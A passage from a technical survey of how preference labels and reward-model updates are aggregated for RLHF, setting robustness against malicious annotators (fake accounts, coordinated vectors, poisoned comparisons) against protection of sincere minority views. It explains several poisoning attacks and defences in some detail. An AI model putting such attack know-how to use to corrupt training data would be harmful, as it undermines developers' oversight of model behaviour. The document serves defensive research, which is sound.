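Trimming moves the result towards the majority because it takes equal numbers from unequal sides. Dropping two votes from each end removes two-thirds of the B votes but only two-sevenths of the A votes. In general, if a share p of people vote for A and the operator drops a share α from each end, the result is

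(p − α) / (1 − 2α),

as long as each side has more than α of the votes. An even split stays even, while a minority no larger than α disappears.

The distortion grows when a developer turns these shares into Bradley–Terry scores. Raising A's share from 0.70 to 0.83 nearly doubles the score gap, from 0.85 to 1.61, and at 1.0 the gap is infinite.

Trimming the same ten votes can move the result closer to honest opinion or further from it, depending on which side the adversaries took. Suppose two of the ten voters are adversaries. If both voted for B, the honest voters split seven to one for A, a share of 0.875, and the trimmed mean of 0.83 is closer to this than the plain mean of 0.70. If both voted for A, the honest voters split five to three for A, a share of 0.625, and the trimmed mean is further from this than the plain mean.

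### Graded scores and exaggeration

Trimming is less harmful when people give graded scores that cluster around a common value. Suppose nine honest people score a response 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of ten, and an adversary gives it 0. The mean is 6.3, the mean after trimming two scores from each end is 6.83, and the median is 7. Without the adversary, all three are 7, because the honest scores are symmetric and the high scores that trimming removes balance the low ones.

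However, if the honest scores form two separate groups, graded scores behave like votes. When seven people give a response 8 and three give it 2, the mean is 6.2, the trimmed mean is 7.0 and the median is 8. A finer scale helps protect people who differ slightly from the majority, but does little for a minority with the opposite view.

Graded scores also let sincere people exaggerate. Suppose three annotators think a response deserves 4, 6 and 8 on an open-ended scale. If the third reports 14 instead of 8, the mean rises from 6 to 8, the score that annotator wants. The median stays at 6 as long as the third annotator reports 6 or more. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. The median has this property, provided a fixed rule picks one of the two middle values when the number of people is even.

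Making a rule strategyproof reduces its accuracy. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in squared error. For a single number, the median's total squared error is at most twice the mean's, and no other deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. In the ten-vote example, the total is 2.1 for the mean and 3 for the median, a ratio of 1.43. The ratio reaches 2 when the votes split evenly. For a linear model with d coefficients, the best possible guarantee is a ratio of d + 1, so the worst-case loss grows with the number of coefficients.

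A lottery can do better. For a single number, the paper's method can return the mean half the time and one randomly chosen person's report the other half. If people want to minimize their expected distance from the result, nobody gains by lying, and the expected squared error is at most 1.5 times the minimum. In the ten-vote example, the lottery's expected result is 0.70, so unlike the median, it preserves the minority's share on average. If people want to minimize expected squared distance instead, no lottery can improve on the factor of 2.

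### Responses that few people have rated

A breakdown point of one half applies to the ratings of a single response, and adversaries can choose which responses to rate. Suppose 1,000 honest annotators each rate 20 of 10,000 responses. Each response then gets two honest ratings on average, so three malicious accounts can set the median of a typical response despite being only 0.3% of annotators. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Sparse Voting* that on large platforms some items will have no honest ratings. A single malicious account can set the median of such an item.

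Collecting more ratings does not always limit one annotator's influence on the median. Allouah and colleagues give an example in which half of an even-numbered crowd scores an item low and half scores it high. One additional voter can then move the median from the low score to the high one, however large the crowd is. A question of values on which honest people are evenly divided would produce this pattern.

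They therefore propose a different protection, called Lipschitz resilience. A voting rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most L, which the operator chooses. Neither the mean nor the median satisfies this for any L, because one voter who can report any number can move the mean without limit, and the median can jump as in the example.

### Two estimators with a cap on influence

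The quadratically regularized median adds one term to the ordinary median. The median is the value z that minimizes the total distance to everyone's scores. The regularized version minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σᵢ |z − θᵢ|,

where θᵢ is voter i's score. The extra term keeps the result near zero, which represents a neutral score, until enough voters move it away. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with the same force, no matter how far away that score is. With L = 0.1, one voter who gives a score of 1 moves an unrated response from 0 to only 0.1. Five such voters move it to 0.5, and ten move it to 1. An ordinary median would reach 1 after a single vote.

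The Lipschitz-robustified mean caps influence differently. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the quadratically regularized median with a cap of L/4, and use it as a centre.
2. Move every score that lies more than Ln/4 from the centre to the edge of that range, where n is the number of voters.
3. Average the results.

The range widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, then with at least 8Δ/L voters the range includes every score, so the result equals the ordinary mean. For Δ = 1 and L = 0.1, that takes 80 voters. The operator does not need to know Δ in advance, which makes the method more useful on scales without fixed limits. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, the ordinary mean already meets a cap of 0.1 once about 20 people have voted, because one more score can move it by at most 2/(n + 1).

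The guarantee applies to each account separately, so F malicious accounts can move a score by up to F·L. With L = 0.1, ten fake accounts can raise an unrated response from neutral to the top of a scale that ends at 1. But if 1,000 honest people have rated the response, the Lipschitz-robustified mean is an ordinary average, and the ten accounts move it by at most 0.02. Responses with few honest ratings are most at risk, and they make up most of a preference dataset.

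Lowering L forces an attacker to use more accounts, but it also reduces the influence of each honest voter. With L = 0.01, an attacker needs 100 accounts to move an unrated response's score by 1, but the operator needs 800 voters to guarantee that the result is the ordinary mean. Allouah and colleagues also prove the bound for weighted votes. An operator could, for example, give unverified accounts a weight of 0.1, so that each could move a score only a tenth as far. This only helps if the operator can tell real people from fake accounts.

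### Mehestan

People also use rating scales differently. One annotator may give good responses 6 out of 10 while another gives them 9, and if they rate different responses, their scores are not comparable. Stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 can fail, because the worst response a person saw gets a 0 even if it was excellent, and the best gets a 1 even if it was poor. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method that rescales each person's scores separately can always recover the true scores, even if everyone is honest and agrees.

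The Mehestan algorithm rescales each person's scores by comparing them with other people's. It first stretches everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. When two people have each given different scores to the same two items, it compares the gap between one person's scores with the gap between the other's to estimate how much to stretch one scale to match the other. The Lipschitz-robustified mean combines these estimates into one stretch per person, and a similar step finds how far to shift each person's scores. Finally, Mehestan takes the quadratically regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item. Malicious voters can affect the result through honest people's scales as well as through their own votes, so each step uses a cap of L/7 to keep a voter's total effect within L.

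Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, if enough people rate each item. The sufficient number is 8/L times the square of the ratio of the largest gap between true scores to the smallest. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, that ratio is 4, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee requires 1,280 ratings per item. It also requires every pair of voters to have rated at least two of the same items, with each voter giving those two items different scores. PRISM is far from meeting these conditions.

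The guarantee also assumes that all honest voters share the same preferences and differ only in how they use the scale, so it does not apply when honest voters disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover even the preferences shared by a majority of active voters when the rest disagree.

They make the same assumption in their experiments. They simulated 150 voters and 300 items with random true scores, and gave each honest voter a different scale. To bias which items people rated, they hid the best fifth from half of the voters and the worst fifth from the other half. Over 20 runs, they measured the correlation between each method's results and the true scores.

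Without attackers, the plain median failed to recover the scores. Mehestan recovered them once people rated enough items, while a median of separately rescaled scores did not, even with many more ratings. When ratings were very scarce, Mehestan did worse than that simpler method, probably because too few voters had rated the same items. With the cap (L = 0.1), Mehestan did only slightly worse than without it.

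In the attack, every malicious voter rated every item and submitted the same random scores, while each honest voter rated about 8% of items. A typical item therefore had about 12 honest ratings, so 13 attackers would have outnumbered the honest voters on it. Mehestan with L = 0.1 tolerated the attackers better than the uncapped version, which did poorly because attackers could distort everyone's scales. The attackers had no particular target, and a group that concentrated on a few items would be a harder test of the cap.

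Allouah and colleagues also propose publishing measures of polarization alongside each score. These show how far the voters on each side of the median are from the final result, and they put the same kind of cap on each voter's effect. A developer could use them to find responses on which people disagree sharply, since that disagreement may not be visible from the score alone.

### A median across annotators' reward estimates

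Before taking a median across annotators, a developer with preference labels has to turn each annotator's comparisons into numbers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by fitting a separate linear reward model for each annotator. Each response has d features, such as its formality or how religious its tone is, and an annotator's reward for the response is a weighted sum of those features.

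Averaging annotators' reward models gives annotators an incentive to exaggerate their preferences. In one example, annotator 1 cares only about the first of two features and annotator 2 only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Response a has 1/2 of each feature, while response b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. The total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the system chooses a, which is worth 1/2 to annotator 1. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the total reward for a falls to 1/2 and the system chooses b, which is worth 3/4 to annotator 1. Annotators can do this with ordinary preference labels by choosing the responses that someone with the false weights would prefer. In another example, one strategic annotator among many reduces the group's average reward from near its maximum to almost zero.

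Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose among three or more outcomes must always follow one fixed voter. If that voter's favourite response is worthless to everyone else, almost all of the possible benefit is lost.

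Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by restricting the problem. It assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by making its replies more formal without making them more religious. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Find each annotator's MLE.
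2. Put a margin of error around it, which shrinks as the annotator supplies more labels.
3. For every combination of weights within these margins, take the median across annotators separately for each feature, which is one of several ways to extend a median to vectors.
4. Choose the behaviour with the best worst-case reward over all these medians.

If the estimates are exact, nobody gains by lying. Because the features are independent, the best behaviour sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. An annotator who wants more formality therefore changes nothing by reporting a weight of 100 instead of 1, and reporting a negative weight can only push the result toward less formality.

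With real labels, the estimates contain errors, and an annotator with a weak preference might exaggerate it to keep an error from reversing its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with high probability, the gain from lying is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic terms. The number of features is d, the number of comparisons per annotator is n, and κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons give little information about some of the things the system might do. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With 15 features and 19 comparisons, the PRISM median, √(d/n) is 0.89. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 1,500 comparisons per annotator.

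The bound covers annotators who lie to get responses they prefer, including dissenters who exaggerate. It does not deter someone who wants the system to fail. Such a person can push the median only as far as a neighbouring honest value, but this can change the median's sign on a feature that divides honest annotators almost evenly.

The cost in policy quality comes from using a median instead of an average, and from estimating each annotator's weights separately. If everyone is truthful, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

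√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

again ignoring logarithmic terms and a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour. Adding annotators shrinks √(d/k) but increases k√(d/n). To keep k√(d/n) constant, doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many comparisons from each. This is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller.

The √(d/k) part depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as more annotators join. This is reasonable when preferences are symmetric around their average, but can fail when they are skewed. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly favour religious replies, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly dislike them, with a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.34, but the median is 0.1, so the system makes its replies as religious as possible. Adding annotators in the same proportions does not change this. The method prevents the minority from gaining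 influence by overstating its feelings, but it also gives no extra weight to feelings that really are strong.

### What remains of a 30% minority

The table below shows how much of a 30% minority each of the simpler methods preserves. Votes for A count as +1 and votes for B as −1, and L is 0.1. A result of s means that B's share is (1 − s)/2.

| Method | B's share with 7 votes to 3 | B's share with 70 votes to 30 |
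|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 30% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 17% | 17% |
| Median | 0% | 0% |
| Quadratically regularized median | 30% | 0% |
| Lipschitz-robustified mean | 40% | 30% |

The regularized median preserves the minority only while votes are few. Its result depends on the majority's lead in votes. With L = 0.1, a lead of ten is enough to reduce the minority's share to zero, so it would treat a split of 505 to 495 as unanimous. The Lipschitz-robustified mean gives B 40% in the small sample because it pulls the result towards neutral when there is little data, and it approaches the true share as votes accumulate. Of the methods with a cap, it is the better choice for dissenters. But if the 30 B voters are colluders and every honest person chose A, the median is right and both means are wrong by 30 percentage points.

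Preserving the minority's share in the estimate helps the minority only if the trained system uses that share. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, benefits each annotator as much, on average, as a system that picks a random annotator for each question and follows their choice. The proof assumes that rewards are linear and that training and deployment involve the same questions. If every question divided people 70 to 30, the minority would get its way about 30% of the time. This requires a model that varies its answers in proportion to the estimated preferences. A model that always gives the highest-scoring reply would never give the minority's, even if the reward model had captured the split accurately.

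Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that this kind of proportional system is strategyproof when annotators' choices are perfectly consistent, because each label counts as one vote and annotators gain nothing by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about existing methods because they study systems that choose the response with the highest combined reward, where the strength of a reported preference can change the outcome.

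Proportional influence can still serve a minority badly. If a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, the system mostly follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in total welfare has no upper limit, though they found only limited losses in four real datasets. In Community Alignment, however, some of the 2,387 annotators they modelled would have been worse off under pooled RLHF than if the system had picked between responses at random.

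*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends modelling annotators' differences explicitly, partly so that attackers cannot exploit the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues use such a model to guarantee every annotator a minimum level of welfare, giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This removes the worst harms but lowers average welfare somewhat. The extra weight protects a sincere dissenter, but an adversary could gain it too by reporting preferences opposed to everyone else's.

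## Robust averaging of reward-model updates from many annotators

Fitting a separate reward model for each annotator takes far more labels than most annotators supply. A developer can instead train one shared reward model and limit each annotator's influence on every training step. The methods come mostly from federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant computes a change to the model and sends it to a central server, which combines the changes. A Byzantine participant may send anything, including messages coordinated with others. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that a single Byzantine participant can skew a plain average arbitrarily.

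Most of the experiments below used handwritten digits, photographs or hospital records. Only *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Uma Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) used preference data, and its test covered a single prompt.

### From labels to vectors

Each label pushes the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in some direction. Let p be the model's current probability that response A beats response B, and let g be the vector of parameter changes that raises the score gap between them fastest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label for A contributes (1 − p)g and a label for B contributes −pg. If seven annotators choose A and three choose B, the average is

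0.7(1 − p)g − 0.3pg = (0.7 − p)g,

so training stops when p reaches 0.7, the share of people who prefer A.

An annotator can choose only between these two vectors, and neither is longer than g. Attackers are therefore much weaker than the Byzantine participants in the theorems, unless their own devices compute the updates.

The same formula also makes a sincere dissenter's update look more like an outlier as the model fits the majority better. When p is 0.7, each B voter's vector is more than twice as long as each A voter's, and when p is 0.95, it is 19 times as long.

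In each round, the developer averages the updates from each annotator's labels into one vector per annotator, combines these vectors and uses the result to adjust the model. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) analyses an early version of this method for distributed computing. It proves that the method can tolerate just under half of the participants being Byzantine, even if the attackers know everything about the system and are different participants in each round.

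### Rules for combining the vectors

The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean apply the single-number methods to each entry of the vectors. This can discard information even when no annotators disagree. Suppose only 20 of 100 annotators have labelled medical questions, and all 20 of their updates move a parameter that affects only medical answers in the same direction. The other 80 vectors have a zero in that entry, so the median is zero and the parameter doesn't change. A plain average would keep a fifth of the 20 annotators' average update. Real networks rarely have a parameter that affects only one topic, but when each annotator labels 19 comparisons, only a minority of annotators will cover many of the topics.

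The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It treats each vector as a whole, but if more than half of the vectors are identical, it equals that shared vector regardless of the others.

For n submitted vectors and up to q attackers, Krum scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its n − q − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the vector with the lowest score. With ten annotators and q = 3, each score depends on the five nearest neighbours. An attacker's vector can be chosen only if it is close to several honest ones, which limits the harm it can do. The drawback is that the result does not include the other nine annotators' vectors.

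Centered clipping starts from a guess v at the average and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is annotator i's vector and τ is a radius. Vectors within the radius count in full. A vector further away counts as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction, so every annotator keeps some influence.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) propose a preparatory step called bucketing. The server shuffles the vectors, splits them into small groups and averages each group. It then applies one of the other rules to the group averages, which vary less than the original vectors.

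For each rule, the table gives the value of p at which training stops with the seven A voters and three B voters. The clipping radius is half the length of g.

| Rule | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.83 |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median or Krum | approaches 1 |
| Centered clipping | 0.79 |
| Coordinate-wise median after bucketing in pairs | about 0.67 on average |

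Under the medians and Krum, the combined vector is always (1 − p)g, so every round pushes towards A and the minority's votes have no effect. Clipping shortens only the B voters' vectors, which are longer. If the clipping radius is at least 0.7 times the length of g, training with clipping would also stop at p = 0.70.

Bucketing preserves the minority's influence by chance. The three B voters fall into three different pairs two-thirds of the time, and the median of the five pairs is then a mixed pair. But three attackers would be split up just as often, and would then control a majority of the pairs. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that bucketing in pairs can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

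### Honest participants with unusual data

Karimireddy and colleagues tested these rules on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 participants and no attackers. They made some digits much rarer than others and ran two versions of the test, one where every participant had a similar mix of digits and one where the mix differed between participants. The table gives the trained model's accuracy in per cent.

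| Rule | Similar data | Unequal data | Unequal data, with bucketing in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 97.34 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 98.75 |

With unequal data, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median only 80.36%, although every participant was honest. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the models trained with Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches did not help, because the differences between participants' updates were persistent rather than random. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy, and centered clipping lost none.

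They also tested attackers who copied one honest participant's updates. No filter can pick out these copies, because each one is an honest update, but together they give that participant's data several times its proper weight. When a fifth of the participants were copiers and the data were unequal, the defences did more damage than the attack. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% with Krum. A group of sincere annotators who share one outlook could have a similar effect on a preference dataset.

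### An error that more labels cannot remove

An unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with rare data, and the server cannot tell which. To bound the resulting error, Karimireddy and colleagues call an aggregation rule robust if its output's expected squared distance from the honest average is at most a constant times δρ², where δ is the fraction of contaminated updates and ρ² is an upper limit on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. They proved that Krum and the geometric median meet this standard after suitable bucketing, and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

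Some error is unavoidable with any averaging rule. Suppose a share δ of annotators send the same vector, at distance D from the one everyone else sends. The honest average is the majority's vector if this smaller group are attackers, but lies δD away if they are honest. The submitted vectors are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least δD/2 in one of them. With δ = 0.1 and D = 1, the unavoidable error is 0.05.

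When everyone is honest, the vectors' average squared distance from their mean is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D². The squared error δ²D²/4 therefore equals δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), which is slightly more than δζ²/4. The expected squared distance between two randomly chosen honest vectors is 2ζ², so ζ² and ρ² measure the same disagreement. The error grows with the number of attackers and with the disagreement among honest annotators, and it is zero if either is zero. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't reduce it.

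Karimireddy and colleagues found one way around the bound. If a model is flexible enough to fit every honest participant's data at once, the honest updates all shrink to zero during training, and an attacker's updates stand out. That assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, because each image has one correct label, but it fails when seven people prefer a religious reply and three prefer a secular one to the same question. The difference between the two groups' vectors is (1 − p)g − (−pg) = g for every value of p, so training never brings the vectors together. Only a model with different scores for different people could fit both groups.

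### Planning for attackers who are not there

The operator of a robust rule has to choose the number of attackers, f̂, that it should withstand. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when f̂ differs from the true number, f.

Any n − f̂ of the n vectors could be the ones from honest people, so the definition of robustness applies to every such set. The squared distance between the rule's output and the set's average must be at most κ times the set's spread, where κ is a constant and the spread is the average squared distance of the set's vectors from their average.

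If f̂ = 3 and, of ten annotators, seven report 0 and three report 1, the seven could be the only honest ones. Their average is 0 with no spread, so the permitted error is κ × 0 = 0 and the rule must output exactly 0. If all ten are honest, however, the right answer is 0.3. The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it applies to trimmed means, medians, Krum and any other rule with the same guarantee.

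The example also gives a lower limit on κ. If everyone is honest, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 and the spread of the ten answers is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so κ must be at least 0.09/0.21 = 3/7. The general limit is

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

For ten honest people, it rises from 0.11 when the operator plans for one attacker to 0.67 when the operator plans for four.

Centered clipping with a fixed radius and bucketing in pairs both preserved some of the three B voters' influence in the earlier table. They could do so because neither gives this guarantee against three attackers in ten, so protecting the minority also leaves attackers some influence. If seven people agree exactly, three attackers can still move the clipped average by up to three-sevenths of the radius, and bucketing in pairs can withstand only two attackers.

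Chen and colleagues tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They divided the photographs among 16 participants and combined the participants' updates with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Any attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attackers planned for | No attackers, fairly similar data | No attackers, very unequal data | Four attackers, very unequal data |
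|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 65.61 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 79.63 | 53.01 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 77.93 | 48.47 | 54.58 |
| 7 | 77.87 | 43.38 | 43.69 |

Planning for seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 2 points with fairly similar data and by 22 points with very unequal data. Planning for too few was worse, lowering accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. An operator who is unsure how many attackers there are therefore has good reason to overestimate, which hurts honest people with unusual data. This reason should be weaker with preference labels, because no label can produce an arbitrarily long vector, so a small underestimate is less likely to ruin the model.

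### No weight beyond the radius

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed giving distant vectors less influence than centered clipping does. They proved that clipping amounts to minimizing the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance for nearby vectors and in proportion to the distance for far ones. A distant vector's pull on the result therefore stays the same however far away it is. In their demonstration, ten honest vectors were scattered around (0, 0) and nine adversarial vectors were clustered around (10, 10). The Huber method ended up away from the honest average even when it started there.

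Their truncated-quadratic method stops counting a vector once it lies outside the radius:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v), summing only over vectors with ‖xᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ.

The server repeats this step, recalculating the radius each time from

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ)(D² + V),

where D is the distance from v to the honest average and V is the honest vectors' spread. It knows neither, so it estimates both using medians.

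In the example with seven A voters and three B voters, more than half of the vectors are identical, so the median-based estimate of the spread is zero. If the operator assumes that 30% of annotators are attackers and starts from the plain average, the B voters fall outside the radius immediately. The result then moves towards the majority's vector, the radius shrinks, and the B voters never regain any weight.

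Wang and colleagues tested the truncated-quadratic method on MNIST with 20 participants, six of them attackers, and moderately unequal data. Its worst accuracy across six kinds of attack was 93.4%, compared with 86.8% for the coordinate-wise median, the next best, and 9.8% for the Huber method. But the Huber method did slightly better on the two attacks that used ordinary-looking vectors, with 95.1% and 96.3% against the truncated-quadratic method's 93.4% and 95.0%. The truncated-quadratic method's large advantage came from attacks with very long vectors, which an annotator who only chooses between A and B cannot send.

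### Which hospitals lost influence

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (November 2026) measured who loses influence when real institutions train a model together. The study compared eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging, on medical datasets covering heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). Malkani first ran the rules with no attackers and compared each institution's actual influence with its nominal share, so that a value of 1 meant fair treatment.

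In the heart data, the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, lost the most, keeping 0.49 of its share under the median and 0.66 under the geometric median. In the skin data, the largest centre lost the most despite holding 53.4% of the training images. It kept only 0.48 of an equal one-sixth share under the median and 0.43 under the geometric median, while the smallest centre had more than 1.5 times its share. Balanced accuracy, which weights each lesion type equally, fell from 49.6% with plain averaging to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

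The medians, the trimmed mean and centered clipping tended to give less influence to hospitals whose updates were further from the combined result, whatever their size. Clipping was the mildest of these methods. It scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the breast cancer and skin data, and 2.5 points higher than plain averaging on the heart data.

Weighting each hospital by its number of patients created a different problem. When one centre holds more than half of the total weight, the weighted median is that centre's update. In the skin data, the other five centres had almost no influence, and local accuracy at one of them fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median. If the dominant centre turned hostile, it controlled the result completely. A developer who weights annotators by their number of labels and takes a weighted median runs the same risk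 when one account or contractor supplies most of the data.

Malkani then made individual hospitals attack, and compared each run with one in which the same hospital was absent. This separates the damage done by false updates from the loss of honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted medians, trimmed mean and centered clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its honest data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of the attack. In the heart data, these rules lost 15.0 to 19.1 points when either of the two largest hospitals was absent, and at most 2.6 more when it attacked. Wrongly excluding an honest contributor can therefore do more damage than a successful attack on a defended system.

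A subtler attack, using updates within the normal range of honest variation, reversed the usual ranking of the rules. In the heart data, it barely changed the lowest accuracy among honest hospitals under plain averaging, but reduced it by 9.5 points under the median.

The experiments used three datasets with four to six participants and simple models, so they cannot show how large these effects would be among thousands of annotators. The effects are in the same direction as in the MNIST results, though, and here the differences between participants came from real patients instead of an artificial split.

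### Outliers that only show up as a group

Outliers are harder to find when a reward model has many parameters. Suppose each honest annotator's update is a vector of 10,000 entries, each varying independently around zero with a variance of 1. A typical honest vector then has a length of about √10,000 = 100, but its component in any given direction is only about 1. Now suppose 10% of annotators are attackers who all send vectors of length 100 in one agreed direction. These vectors are no longer than the honest ones, and each is about 141 away from a typical honest vector, which is also the typical distance between two honest vectors. But together they move the average by 10.

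*Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) notes that discarding vectors far from most others leaves an error proportional to the contamination fraction times the diameter of the honest data. In most settings that diameter grows with the number of dimensions, so checking vectors one at a time becomes less useful as models get larger.

Spectral filtering looks for the trace that attackers leave as a group. In the example, the variance along the attackers' direction is about 900, compared with about 1 in other directions. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, describe the basic filter:

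1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. Measure how far each vector lies from the average along that direction.
3. Remove the vectors that lie unusually far out, or reduce their weight.
4. Repeat until no direction has more variance than honest vectors would produce.

The filter works because a small group cannot move the average without adding variance. To shift the average by m, a share ε of the vectors must lie about m/ε away, which adds variance of roughly ε(m/ε)² = m²/ε. If the filter keeps the variance in every direction near 1, the shift is limited, up to a constant factor, to about √ε, or 0.32 for 10% attackers. This limit does not depend on the number of parameters.

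Attackers can slow the basic filter by spreading their vectors over many directions, because the filter may have to handle those directions one at a time. Dong and colleagues score each vector across all high-variance directions at once, giving the most weight to the most suspicious directions. With these scores, the filter's running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data.

A sincere split in opinion also adds variance. With seven A voters and three B voters, the average is (0.7 − p)g. Each A voter is 0.3 times the length of g from the average, and each B voter is 0.7 times the length of g away on the other side. If the variance is greatest in this direction and exceeds the operator's limit, the filter removes the B voters first. An operator who sets the limit using factual questions, on which honest people mostly agree, will set it too low for questions of value.

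The guarantee in *Resilience* has a similar weakness. Steinhardt and colleagues call a set of honest vectors resilient if its average barely changes when anyone removes a small share of them, and they prove that robust estimation is possible for such sets. The ten voters are not very resilient, because removing the three B voters moves the average by 0.3g. The theorem still holds, but it permits a large error on the questions that divide people. If attackers control half of the vectors, they can submit a shifted copy of the honest set, and no method can tell which half is genuine. A method can still offer both averages as candidates, much as models with a separate answer for each group do.

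### Repairing comparisons without annotator identities

All of these rules need annotator identities, which many public datasets lack. CURATRON instead works from pooled results and looks for comparisons that don't fit with the others.

Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds of preferring the first to the fourth should be 3, the difference between their scores. Adding the log-odds for the first over the second and the second over the fourth also gives 1 + 2 = 3, and going through the third response instead gives 2 + 1 = 3. If the recorded value for the first over the fourth is −3, it conflicts with both sums and is probably the corrupted one.

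CURATRON applies this idea to the whole table of log-odds. Without sampling noise, a table that follows the Bradley–Terry model has rank 2, so every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows. The method first fills in missing comparisons with an algorithm for completing low-rank tables. It then uses robust principal component analysis to split the completed table into a low-rank table and a sparse table of corruptions, and ranks the responses using the low-rank table.

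Nguyen and colleagues tested CURATRON on 15 language-model responses to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 Turbo ranked the responses, and the researchers built a table of 105 comparisons from that ranking. They then deleted some entries and added random errors to others. With half of the entries missing and no corruption, it recovered the table exactly. With none missing and 35% corrupted, the reconstruction error was about 6%. With 15% missing and another 15% corrupted, the error was about 4%.

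The proof covers much less corruption than the experiment. For Bradley–Terry data with no missing comparisons, it allows each response to appear in at most n/(1024μ²) corrupted comparisons, where n is the number of responses and μ is at least 1. With 15 responses, it allows no corrupted comparisons, and allowing one per response would require at least 1,024 responses. The good results on the travel prompt are therefore evidence about random errors in one synthetic table, and the theorem adds little support for them.

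A deliberate attacker could also avoid leaving a contradiction by raising one response's log-odds by the same amount in every comparison. This has the same effect as raising the response's score, so the altered table still fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Sincere preferences, however, can produce contradictions. If most people prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its tone, no set of scores fits all three results, and CURATRON would have to treat at least part of this honest pattern as corruption. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the flagged comparisons to identify malicious annotators and stop them from contributing. That would require the missing annotator identities, and some of the people flagged might have judged different pairs by different standards.

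## How well filters separate spammers and attackers from dissenters

Most experiments in earlier sections simulated bad annotators and left out sincere minorities. Fleisig and colleagues instead ran three common filters on labels from real people, some of whom the datasets' creators had marked as spammers. They measured how many spammers each filter found and how filtering changed the range of opinion in the remaining labels.

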